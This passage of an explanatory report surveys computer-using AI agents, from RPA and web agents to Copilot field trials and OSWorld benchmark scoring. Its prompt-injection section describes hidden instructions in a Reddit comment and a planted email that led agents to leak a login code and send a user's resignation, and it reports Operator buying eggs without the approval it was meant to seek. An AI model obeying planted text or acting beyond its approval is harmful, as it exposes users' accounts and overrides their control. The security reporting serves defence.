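A company can also combine an agent with ordinary code. The agent in this test navigated the website itself, but ordinary code chose the exams by date and keyword, downloaded the files and removed duplicates. Schulz and colleagues recommend this division because it gives the model fewer chances to misinterpret the task and costs less to run. They also describe earlier research in which a language model wrote a script to extract data from a website that then ran without the model. If the page changed, the model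 could write a new script.

RPA companies have also added agents to their products. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how many established automation platforms now let customers put an agent into a fixed sequence of steps. The agent might summarise an incoming email, draft a reply or decide which employee should receive it, while the rest of the sequence runs as before. Firms that use these products have published little about how much time they save.

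Agents should be able to handle more exceptions, but exceptions will not disappear. When O2 took advance orders for a new iPhone, some customers placed the same order several times, and the robot sent them several phones. A person would probably have realised that most of them wanted only one. A language model might too, but it couldn't know whether a particular customer was ordering for the whole family. Somebody would still have to ask the customer, or decide that O2 should risk sending too few phones rather than too many.

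Permissions also remain a problem. O2's robot could do only what was in its script, so giving it a login was fairly safe, but an agent with the same login could do anything the login allowed. GitHub makes Copilot ask before it controls an application, and organisations can turn the feature off. These controls are coarse, because an agent allowed to use an accounting program to record invoices could also use it to delete them.

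AI agents are harder to audit than RPA scripts. Lacity and colleagues report that early users of RPA saw little risk of breaking regulations, because the software logged everything the robots did. A company can log an agent's actions too, but only a script has rules that an auditor can read to know what it will do next month. In the Brazilian test, the agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and instructions. UiPath's chief executive, Daniel Dines, told investors in December 2026 that businesses using AI for important work need "exactness, governance, and trust". Dines has a commercial interest in this claim, but the agent's uneven results support his point about exactness.

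## Agents for the web, from Google Duplex to ChatGPT Atlas

While companies were buying scripts for their back offices, several technology firms promised software that would use websites on people's behalf to rent cars, order groceries and book restaurant tables. Google showed an early version in 2019. OpenAI released three such products in 2025 and had shut down two of them by August 2026.

### Duplex on the Web, ACT-1 and the Rabbit R1

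At its developer conference in May 2019, Google showed its Assistant booking a rental car on a phone. The software took the trip dates from the user's email and calendar, filled in the rental company's web form page by page, and left the user to confirm. Google called this Duplex on the Web, after a 2018 system that phoned restaurants to book tables. It started with cinema tickets and car rental, and Google later added other tasks, such as changing a leaked password. Each kind of task needed preparation, as the fixed intents of Siri and Alexa did, and Google repeatedly sent a crawler to the websites so that the software could learn their forms. Google ended the service in December 2022 to concentrate on phone calls, and seems never to have published how many people used it.

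In September 2022 the start-up Adept released videos of ACT-1, a model that carried out typed requests in a web browser. In one video it searched a property website for a house within a budget. In another it recorded a sales call in Salesforce, a program for customer records, a task that Adept said could otherwise take more than ten clicks. The videos showed that a model could turn a sentence into clicks on a real website, but Adept chose what to film, so they did not show how often the model failed. Adept raised about $415 million but never put ACT-1 on general sale. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team.

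The start-up Rabbit unveiled the Rabbit R1, a $199 gadget, in January 2024. Its founder, Jesse Lyu, said it would replace phone apps with a "large action model" that had learned to use them by watching people. When the R1 shipped in April, it worked with only four services, including Uber and Spotify, and reviewers found it unreliable. Outside programmers who examined the software said the connections to these services looked like ordinary automation scripts, which would make the R1 closer to robotic process automation than to an agent.

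Press reports that September, citing Lyu, put sales at about 100,000 units and daily users at about 5,000. That would mean almost $20 million in sales, with 5% of buyers using the device on a given day. Nobody independent checked either number, and the 5% can miss owners who used their R1 once or twice a week. Still, 5% is poor for a device meant to replace phone apps, which people use every day. Many people ordered before any reviews appeared, so the sales figure mostly reflects how persuasive the launch was.

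### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers who paid $200 a month. It ran in a browser on OpenAI's servers and, like later agents, worked in a cycle of screenshots and clicks. It handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and was supposed to ask before buying anything. Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him. OpenAI seems never to have said how many people used Operator. In July 2025 it moved Operator's functions into a new product, ChatGPT agent, and closed the Operator site at the end of August.

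ChatGPT agent could also run code and read pages as text, and subscribers on cheaper plans could use it. It is the only OpenAI web agent with reported figures for use over time. In January 2026 The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the project, that four million paying subscribers a week used the agent at its peak, around the launch, or about 11% of the 35 million people who then paid for ChatGPT. A few months later the number had fallen below one million. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

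A drop of more than 75% is terrible, but it isn't quite a retention rate. Some of the later users may have been new, in which case fewer than a quarter of the original users had stayed. But someone who found the agent useful once a month would be missing from most weekly counts. The numbers also come from a single anonymous source.

OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent, according to The Information. ChatGPT had about 680 million weekly users at the time, so the target would have been 68 million people, nearly twice the number of paying subscribers. Either OpenAI planned to offer the agent to free users, or the target referred only to subscribers. If it referred only to subscribers, the agent met the target at launch, and usage then fell far below it.

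The source's explanation was that people did not know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some people didn't know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. Not knowing it existed can explain why most subscribers never tried it, but not why most of the four million people who tried it stopped using it.

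Another reason may be that delegating a short task saves little time. Suppose that booking a restaurant table takes three minutes by hand, and that instructing the agent and checking the booking take one minute each. Even an agent that never failed would save only a minute. If a failure takes another minute to clean up and the user then books by hand, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time to save any time on average. Many of the errands that companies chose for advertising web agents are about this short. OpenAI also suggested longer jobs, such as building a financial model, but these take much longer to check.

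### The Atlas browser

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. A sidebar could answer questions about the page on the screen, and an agent mode could click and type. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, everyone with a Mac could use the browser, but only paying users could use agent mode. OpenAI promised versions for Windows and phones "soon", but apparently never released them.

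OpenAI does not seem to have published any user numbers for Atlas, so the best evidence about its use is a handful of interviews. In Wallstreetcn's *297天后回收Atlas，OpenAI产品战略之变*, a Chinese article about the closure, a student in Australia named Lu Mo describes using Atlas on more than 280 days. She had saved an instruction that turned lecture slides into notes in Chinese and English, and she also used it to translate menus and plan trips. Other regular users liked selecting part of a page and asking about it without copying anything. Agent mode was one of the attractions, but in most of the examples Atlas helped with reading and planning, and the person still did the work. One user said that Atlas gave its agent a lot of freedom but never produced a really impressive example of how to use it. These were enthusiasts, so people who tried Atlas for a week and gave up may have had other complaints.

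OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that it would close Atlas. Sources give different last days because the plan changed. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* quotes James Sun, who ran the browser project, as calling 9 August the "current targeted date", and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users the same date. But by late July, Lu had seen a notice in Atlas that it would stop working at 6 p.m. Pacific time on 13 August. OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, gives no date. The later date is probably right, since the notice came after the announcement.

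The closure shows that OpenAI no longer thought a separate browser was worth the expense. Atlas brought in no subscription revenue of its own. OpenAI had also closed its video generator, Sora, after its head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff in March not to let "side quests" distract them.

OpenAI is shutting down Atlas but still offers web agents. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files, and a separate browser on OpenAI's servers where agents can work remotely. People who prefer Chrome can add a ChatGPT extension to it. Google's closure of Duplex on the Web was more final, because Google kept Duplex's phone calls and dropped the part that used websites.

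Moving the functions does not show that people wanted them, either. A company might put a feature into its main product because the feature is popular, or because that is a less embarrassing way to end a project. Lu thought the new built-in browser was a crude substitute that lacked the bookmarks and sidebar she had liked. We would need to know how many former Atlas users still give the agent tasks, and how many of those tasks it finishes, to tell whether it survived in practice. The closest published figures are for the workplace products that OpenAI promoted instead. One of them, the coding agent Codex, had roughly eight million weekly users by mid-July, according to a company estimate reported by The Next Web (2026), but most of them use it to write software.

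### Comet and Chrome

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a browser called Comet in July 2025. It was available only to subscribers on the company's most expensive plan until October, when it became free for everyone. People also have to change browsers to use Comet. Google instead added an agent to Chrome, which most people already use. In January 2026 it gave paying US subscribers auto browse, which can work through a task across several pages and stops for approval before a purchase. Chrome's huge number of users is little evidence of demand for auto browse, just as sales of Office were little evidence of demand for Clippy. Neither Google nor Perplexity seems to have published retention figures for its agent.

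These products also differ in which computer opens the website, and this affects both security and the law. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western United States, the Comet browser runs on the user's own machine, and when the user asks for something, its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Meta's assistant Muse, released in September 2026, works from a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

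| Product | Computer that opens the website | How the agent gets into accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI's server | The user takes over and logs in |
| Atlas | The user's Mac | Uses the user's existing logins, unless they choose a logged-out mode |
| Comet | The user's computer | Uses the user's existing logins |
| Chrome's auto browse | The user's computer | Uses the user's existing logins |
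| Muse | Meta's server | Uses details the user has stored with Meta |

An agent that works on the user's own computer can use the accounts the user is already logged in to. This is convenient, but if the agent goes wrong, it can reach the user's email, bank and work accounts.

### Prompt injection

An agent that becomes better at using websites is still vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a supplier's email to an agent that handles invoices. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a page together, as text or images, and has no completely reliable way to tell instructions it should follow from information it should only read. For example, a product review could include a sentence telling shopping agents to choose a particular brand, and an agent that followed it would do so as skilfully as it would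 have carried out the user's request.

In August 2025 researchers at Brave demonstrated the danger by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment and asking Comet to summarise the page. Comet instead opened the user's email, found a login code and posted it where an attacker could read it. Perplexity then changed the product. Brave makes a rival browser, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but OpenAI found similar problems in its own browser, Atlas. OpenAI built an automated attacker to test Atlas, and one of the emails it planted got the agent to send the user's resignation to their boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

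OpenAI trained Atlas to resist the attacks the company had found. But in December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to keep the agent logged out when a task didn't need an account, and to give it narrow instructions.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on a test version of Claude's Chrome extension succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. In November 2025, it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that adapted its methods. The tests were different, so the drop doesn't measure improvement exactly, but Claude's resistance to attacks clearly got much better within a few months. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

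Anthropic said that 1% was still a meaningful risk. If each hostile page has an independent 1% chance of fooling an agent, an agent that meets 100 such pages has a 63% chance of being fooled at least once. An attacker also doesn't need to catch any particular user, and one planted comment that a million agents read would fool about 10,000 of them. Most pages are not hostile, so an ordinary user's risk per task is far lower than 1%, but a single successful attack could do a lot of harm.

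The defences also take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. In Chrome, Google uses a second model to check each proposed action against the user's request. This model doesn't see the page, so planted text cannot reach it directly, and the check takes little of the user's time. Asking for approval before every purchase or message protects users only if they read the request, and that reading counts as checking time.

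### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A website's owner may also refuse agents altogether. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity later released the Comet browser, whose agent shopped there anyway. The main dispute was over how the agent identified itself. A browser normally sends each website a short label with the browser's name. Comet's label did not show when its agent was in use, so Amazon could not easily block the agent without also blocking people.

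According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity did this knowingly. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and respect its decisions about agents. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

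Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers directed the agent, so Perplexity was itself entering Amazon's computers without permission. It also said that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option and that the agent created security risks. Perplexity replied that its servers never contacted Amazon's, and that Comet's agent was a tool with no intentions of its own, much like a browser that fills in the user's address at the checkout. Perplexity also accused Amazon of "bullying" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The law firm Jones Day's summary, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), adds Perplexity's claim that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermined its advertising.

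Both sides had money at stake. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about 10% of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest batteries skips the sponsored listings. This gives Amazon a reason to keep out even a perfectly safe agent, though its security complaints may still be true.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled for Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken both laws, and ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. She relied on an earlier case in which Power Ventures had kept using Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

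On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The hacking law punishes "whoever" enters a computer without permission, and the judges read that word to mean a person or a company, not software. On the facts before them, the customer had entered Amazon's computers, using Comet as a tool. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges did not count that as entering Amazon's servers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Comet get in. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because its own expert apparently could not reproduce all of the security problems.

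Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the August ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the ruling stands.

The ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not setting general rules for agents, that Perplexity might still be liable under other kinds of law, and that Amazon could regulate access through its terms of service. They also left open whether a company with more control over its agent would count as entering the website. This could matter for Muse and for the cloud browser in OpenAI's app, because in both cases the company's own computer contacts the website. Those companies could not use Perplexity's main defence, but they could still argue that they were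 acting for the customer.

Amazon changed its approach within two weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes two moves that rely on contract law. Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and blocked Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. People who used Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to as customers. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for an app that sells a restaurant's meals under its own brand, but weaker for an agent that does what a customer could do by hand in their own account.

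### BargainFinder and the shops that blocked it

Merchants faced the same choice in the 1990s. In 1995 Andersen Consulting launched BargainFinder, a program that compared music CD prices across several online shops. About a third of the shops blocked it. Guttman, Moukas and Maes explained in a 1998 survey of shopping agents that these merchants did not want to compete on price alone, and BargainFinder skipped the reviews and other services on their websites. Amazon now complains that agents skip its personalised recommendations. But the survey also found that about as many little-known merchants had asked BargainFinder to include them. Comparison helps unknown shops win customers from established ones.

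In 2000 a federal judge in California sided with one of the websites that refused, eBay, and ordered Bidder's Edge, which collected listings from many auction sites, to stop searching it automatically. The judge treated the searches as a kind of trespass that used up eBay's computing capacity. The Ninth Circuit left room for claims of this kind against Perplexity, but they may be hard to win. California's highest court ruled in 2003 that such a claim requires harm to the computer system, and an agent buying one person's batteries uses little more capacity than the person would.

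Price comparison survived largely because many merchants began paying to be listed. Agents may end up with a similar arrangement. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, says it is unclear whether the big platforms will agree on rules, how money will change hands, and whether shoppers want agents at all. The decline of ChatGPT agent suggests that shoppers may not want them. Amazon is also working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, so shoppers may not get to try them on the largest online store.

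Refusals matter most for jobs that involve many websites. If a price comparison needs five shops, and each has a 90% chance of admitting the agent, the agent can visit all five only 59% of the time, however capable it is. Refusals are less of a problem for office work, because an employer can generally decide whether an agent may use its internal programs. But a clerk who uses an agent to order parts through suppliers' websites still needs the suppliers' permission, and they may not want their prices compared, just as the CD shops didn't.

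## Microsoft 365 Copilot

In March 2023 Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and the meeting program Teams. Clippy had once offered help in most of these programs. There is much better evidence on Copilot than on Clippy or the consumer web agents, because Microsoft let researchers run a large randomised trial. The trial assigned Copilot by chance, so later differences between people with and without it can be credited to the tool.

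### From drafting to carrying out tasks

In its launch announcement, Microsoft described Copilot as a language model combined with a company's calendar, emails, chats, documents and meetings. It could draft a report, summarise a meeting, or answer a question from files the user was allowed to open, but the user had to act on the results.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promised that Microsoft 365 Copilot would "unlock a new wave of productivity growth", as quoted in BGR's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Is An All-New AI Assistant For Your Office Apps*. He gave no figure or date by which to judge the promise.

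In June 2026, Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to all business customers after a three-month preview. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork Following Successful Preview* (2026) describes it as completing multi-step tasks across documents, applications and connected services with little human involvement. Cowork mostly connects directly to other software, but TechRadar's *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* reports that customers in an early-access programme can also let it work through the Edge browser on their own computer. Companies that build their own agents in Copilot Studio, a separate Microsoft tool, have been able to let them control a screen since May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026).

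The trials below took place in 2023 and 2024, so they tested the version of Copilot that drafted and summarised. Microsoft does not seem to have published a similar trial of Cowork.

### "Clippy 2.0"

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, compared Copilot with Clippy in September 2024 and the next month called it "Clippy 2.0". "It just doesn't work, and it doesn't deliver any level of accuracy," he wrote, according to Fortune (2024). He added that he had yet to find anyone who had a "transformational experience" with it (full post in ITPro).

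Benioff was selling a rival product, Agentforce. He repeated the nickname in February 2026 while promoting another rival, Slackbot, according to Fisher (2026) in *Benioff Calls Copilot “Clippy 2.0”… Again, Says Slackbot Solves Customer Context Gaps*. Fluckinger notes in *Salesforce Agentforce Microsoft Copilot AI battle heats up* that the products also do different jobs, since Salesforce's AI is mainly for sales, marketing and customer service, while Microsoft's is for general office work.

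Microsoft told Fortune (2024) in reply that nearly 60% of the 500 largest American companies used Copilot, and that the number of people using it daily had nearly doubled in a quarter. Neither figure measures accuracy, which was Benioff's complaint. A company with 300 licences and 100,000 employees would count as using Copilot.

### A randomised trial in 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft was limiting each firm to 300 licences at the time, and the firms agreed to assign at least 50 of them randomly among workers who had joined the study. The other workers in the study went without Copilot for six months. Nobody had to use it for any particular task. The researchers measured time savings from logs that Microsoft's programs already kept, rather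 than asking workers to estimate them.

Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A Copilot licence cut this by 1.3 hours, or 11% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 1.7 hours). Workers replied to about as many conversations as before, so they weren't saving time by ignoring people. They also had 1.4 more hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes.

The paper's more quoted figure is 3.6 hours a week, or 31%, for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The researchers could not simply compare these people with everyone else, because keen users may differ in other ways. Instead they credited the whole saving to the workers whom the licence had turned into regular users:

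**saving per regular user = average saving per licence ÷ share of workers turned into regular users**

With the trial's figures, 1.29 hours divided by about 0.36 gives 3.6 hours. This assumes that a licence saved no time for people who used Copilot only occasionally. If it saved them some, 3.6 hours is too high. The 1.29-hour figure doesn't depend on this assumption and is the better guide for an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone.

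Time spent in meetings, 5.2 hours a week, did not change measurably. With a licence, documents that several people worked on took about 42 hours less to finish, down from an average of 288 hours (12 days). Documents with one author took as long as before. These figures count all the time between starting and finishing a document, not just hours of work. Time spent in Word did not fall.

In the first weeks, 55% of licence holders used Copilot at least once a week. In the last two months, the share held steady at about 37%. One in ten never used it. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use better than the worker's previous amount of email, writing and meeting time. Training and managers' attitudes may explain this, but the study had no data on either.

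It is hard to tell whether these workers were typical. Firms that volunteer for a trial are probably keener on Copilot than most. But Microsoft's companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), says that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the study, because anyone in it had only a 50% chance of getting a licence.

Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, whose marketing team had recruited the firms. The random assignment and the unflattering results on meetings make deliberate bias unlikely. A more serious limitation is that the logs did not record what people wrote. If a worker generates a long email in half the time, each recipient may spend an extra minute reading it. Some work may also have gone unrecorded, since a person who asks Copilot's separate chat window about their inbox opens fewer emails in Outlook.

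Even if the whole saving is real, 1.3 hours is only about 3% of a 40-hour week. Dillon and colleagues found no clear increase in the total number of documents people completed. They also cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark, where widespread use of chatbots at work had not measurably changed earnings or hours.

### Why email changed and meetings did not

People can change how they deal with email without asking anyone. If Copilot summarises a chain of twenty messages, the reader saves several minutes. But an hour-long meeting of eight people still lasts an hour if one of them has Copilot. That person may be able to stop taking notes, but they need the others to agree before they can shorten the meeting or skip it.

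Dillon and colleagues considered another explanation. When a tool makes meetings more useful, people may hold more of them, which could cancel out any time saved. In that case the mix of meetings should have changed, but time in regular meetings stayed the same. The only change was that people with Copilot were very slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which was within each worker's own control.

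If coordination was the obstacle, Copilot should have changed meetings more in teams where more people had it. The researchers found no such difference, but their test was weak because even in the half of the sample with more licensed colleagues, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot. A firm that gave it to everyone and then cancelled its weekly status meetings might get quite different results.

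A computer-using agent could save time straight away on copying invoices into an accounting program, because that is solitary work, like email. Settling a disputed invoice with a supplier is more like a meeting because it involves someone else, so any time savings might come more slowly.

### The British government's trials

From September to December 2024, 20,000 British government employees tried Copilot. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Microsoft publicized this as "almost 2 weeks per year" less time on administration.

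The 26-minute figure came from a survey near the end of the trial. People chose a range for their average daily time saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the analysts used the midpoint of each range, capped at 60 minutes. Their description of the method mentions no comparison group, and they caution that the savings are self-reported.

Only 7,115 people answered, and they were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Of those who answered, 2% had never used it, while usage records suggest that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. In the worst case, where everyone who didn't answer saved no time, the average would fall to about nine minutes, so the true figure could be well below 26. People can also misjudge how much time they save. In the 2003 laboratory experiment with Clippy-like assistants, people valued the help highly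 although it had not made them any faster.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations in this trial, ran its own evaluation of its 1,000 licences. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), is based mainly on diaries from 300 people, who listed each task they had used Copilot for in one week, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

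The department then adjusted the savings by counting time spent on a task as a loss if the person threw away what Copilot produced or did the task only because they had Copilot. Making images went from a saving of 1.5 hours per task to a loss of half an hour. The saving from drafting documents barely changed, from 1.5 hours to 1.3. The adjustment is strict because it treats every new task as worthless, though a summary that nobody would otherwise have written may still be useful.

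Multiplying the adjusted savings by the number of tasks gives about two hours per person in the week, or 25 minutes a day, almost the same as the 26 minutes in the larger survey. The two evaluations have similar results for how much time people thought they saved, but differ on whether the department benefited.

The department wrote that it had found no "robust evidence" of improved productivity. It also said that it had collected little data on productivity because this was not a key aim, so the finding does not show that Copilot failed. Six colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it. Some users said they spent the saved time on policy work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

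| | Dillon and colleagues | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the data | 7,137 workers in 66 firms | 7,115 of 20,000 licence holders | 300 of 1,000 licence holders |
| Comparison | Workers without a licence, chosen by chance | None described | 11 colleagues, interviewed or observed |
| Measure of time | Software logs | One estimate per person | One estimate per task |
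| Time saved per working day | About 15 minutes, on email alone | 26 minutes | About 25 minutes |

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for the others. They made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the people without Copilot scored 5. Measuring only time would have missed that loss of accuracy. In Excel, the people with Copilot were slower and less accurate. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results.

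### Paid seats and regular use

Microsoft (2026) told investors on 29 July 2026 that it had over 30 million paid Copilot seats. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) put the number of paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million in October, so about 6% of Microsoft's business users had a paid Copilot licence. The share may have risen since July, but Microsoft did not give a new Copilot total in October (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

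Employers buy these seats, often in large batches. EY bought 400,000 seats of the E7 package, which combines Copilot with security software and other products. Like Office sales in Clippy's day, these purchases don't show how many people use the assistant.

Microsoft's statements about use are encouraging but vague. In October it said daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). It gave no starting number, and some of the growth must come from new seats. In July it said "average weekly engagement" was on par with Outlook and Teams. If engagement means time, this is hard to believe, since workers in the randomised trial spent almost 12 hours a week on email. The phrase may mean only that a similar share of people open each program in a given week.

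The most detailed public figures come from the trials. At the Department for Business and Trade, 64% of licence holders used Copilot in a typical week, but they averaged only 1.14 actions per working day.

Spending on individual tasks could become better evidence. Microsoft now bills for some Cowork tasks by use, and said in October that the number of customers paying this way had grown by over 75% in a quarter. But Millward reports that from 1 December 2026 this billing is on by default for small businesses, with a monthly limit that can be set to zero. Growth after that date will partly reflect the default.

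### How far the comparison with Clippy holds

Microsoft promoted Clippy and Copilot by placing them in programs that people already had to use. Clippy came with every copy of Office, and the E7 package gives Copilot to employees who never asked for it. Copilot in Word offers to write a draft when someone opens a blank document, at about the point when Clippy used to offer help with a letter. Microsoft does not seem to have published how often people accept such offers or turn them off.

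Microsoft never showed that people kept using Clippy by choice. In the randomised trial of Copilot, more than a third of licence holders were still using it each week after several months, although nobody required them to. The weekly share fell by about a third from its peak, compared with a reported drop of 75% or more for ChatGPT agent. Clippy could point users to the right command, but Copilot did part of the work itself and reduced the time people spent on email by an amount measurable in the logs.

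Benioff was therefore wrong to suggest that Copilot was as useless as Clippy, although he was partly right about its accuracy. In the department's survey, 22% of respondents had caught Copilot presenting false information as fact, and Copilot users did badly on spreadsheets and slides. He was also right that it had transformed few people. One civil servant with dyslexia said Copilot had made them more confident about writing reports, but also said, "It's not revolutionary, it's not going to change how I do my work".

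## OSWorld and the measurement of computer use

Most of the published evidence on computer-using agents consists of benchmark scores, whereas the Copilot trials measured how people spent their working day. The best-known benchmark is OSWorld, released in April 2024 by XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. AI companies regularly quote scores on OSWorld or its much harder successor when they launch a model.

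### 369 short tasks

OSWorld has 369 tasks, which the agent does on a virtual machine with a real operating system, usually Linux. The agent uses ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. Each task consists of a starting state (for example, an open document), an instruction (such as to add page numbers) and a script that checks the result. When the agent stops, the script inspects the final state of the machine, for example by opening the saved file and looking for page numbers. The agent passes or fails each task, and its score is the share it passes.

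The script checks only the result, so an agent that adds the page numbers with a short Python program passes just as one that uses the menus does. This is fair to an agent that finds a quicker method, but it means an agent can score highly without being good at using menus.

In 2024 the best model passed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, while people passed 72.36%. The people were computer science students who had not seen the tasks, so somebody who used GIMP every day would probably have done better. OpenAI's Operator reached 38% in January 2025, and by the end of that year the best agent matched the students. In June, R&D World (2026) listed scores of 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed an agent at 90.2% in August.

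The 2026 scores are for a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab addressed more than 300 problems in the original, including websites that had changed, unclear instructions and unreliable checks. It also warned on the *OSWorld* website in July 2025 that eight tasks involving Google Drive might fail during setup. Repairs like these raise scores even if the agents haven't improved, but they can't explain most of a rise from 12% to more than 85%.

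### What the rise shows

Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and found that about 15% need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and Python scripts. Many instructions are somewhat ambiguous, so the score partly measures how well an agent guesses what the task's writer meant. About 10% of tasks have errors serious enough to invalidate them, a rate Epoch AI considers normal for a benchmark.

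These findings make the score harder to interpret, but agents must still have become much better at using the graphical interface. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026. Even if it passed all of the 45% of tasks that need little or no clicking, it would still have passed about three-quarters of the tasks that do need the interface (41 of the remaining 55 percentage points). Yutori also lists this run among those in which the agent had neither the accessibility tree nor a separate channel for running code, although an agent can still open a terminal and type commands in such a setup.

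Small differences between the best models' scores mean very little. The gap between 85.0% and 85.4% is one or two tasks, and Epoch AI estimates that about 37 tasks are invalid. A typical task also takes a person only about two minutes, and few jobs that short are worth delegating one at a time.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to find where agents go wrong. AI models calibrated against human annotations judge the subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this version and 83.4% on OSWorld. The failures included mistaken clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

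### Wrong verdicts

Benchmarks sometimes mark a task as failed when the agent has completed it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The reviewers concluded that 23 of the verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). In 16 of these cases the checker had rejected a task the agent had completed, and in the other seven the task itself was broken.

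For OSWorld, 10 of 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. One task involved the battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing because its answer did not match the expected text.

If the OSWorld error rate applied to an agent that scored 86%, correcting the false failures would raise its score to about 88.5%. The true error rate may be higher for strong agents, because impossible tasks make up a larger share of their failures. But Dong and colleagues did not examine any passes, some of which may also be wrong, so their audit cannot show whether OSWorld scores are too low or too high overall. The reviewers also often disagreed. On the 104 cases they shared, individual reviewers considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong.

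Of the 122 genuine failures in the audit, only 14% came from errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong control. Another 35% came from planning errors, and 39% from failing to check results or respond to them. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept displaying "No Results".

### More websites, lower scores

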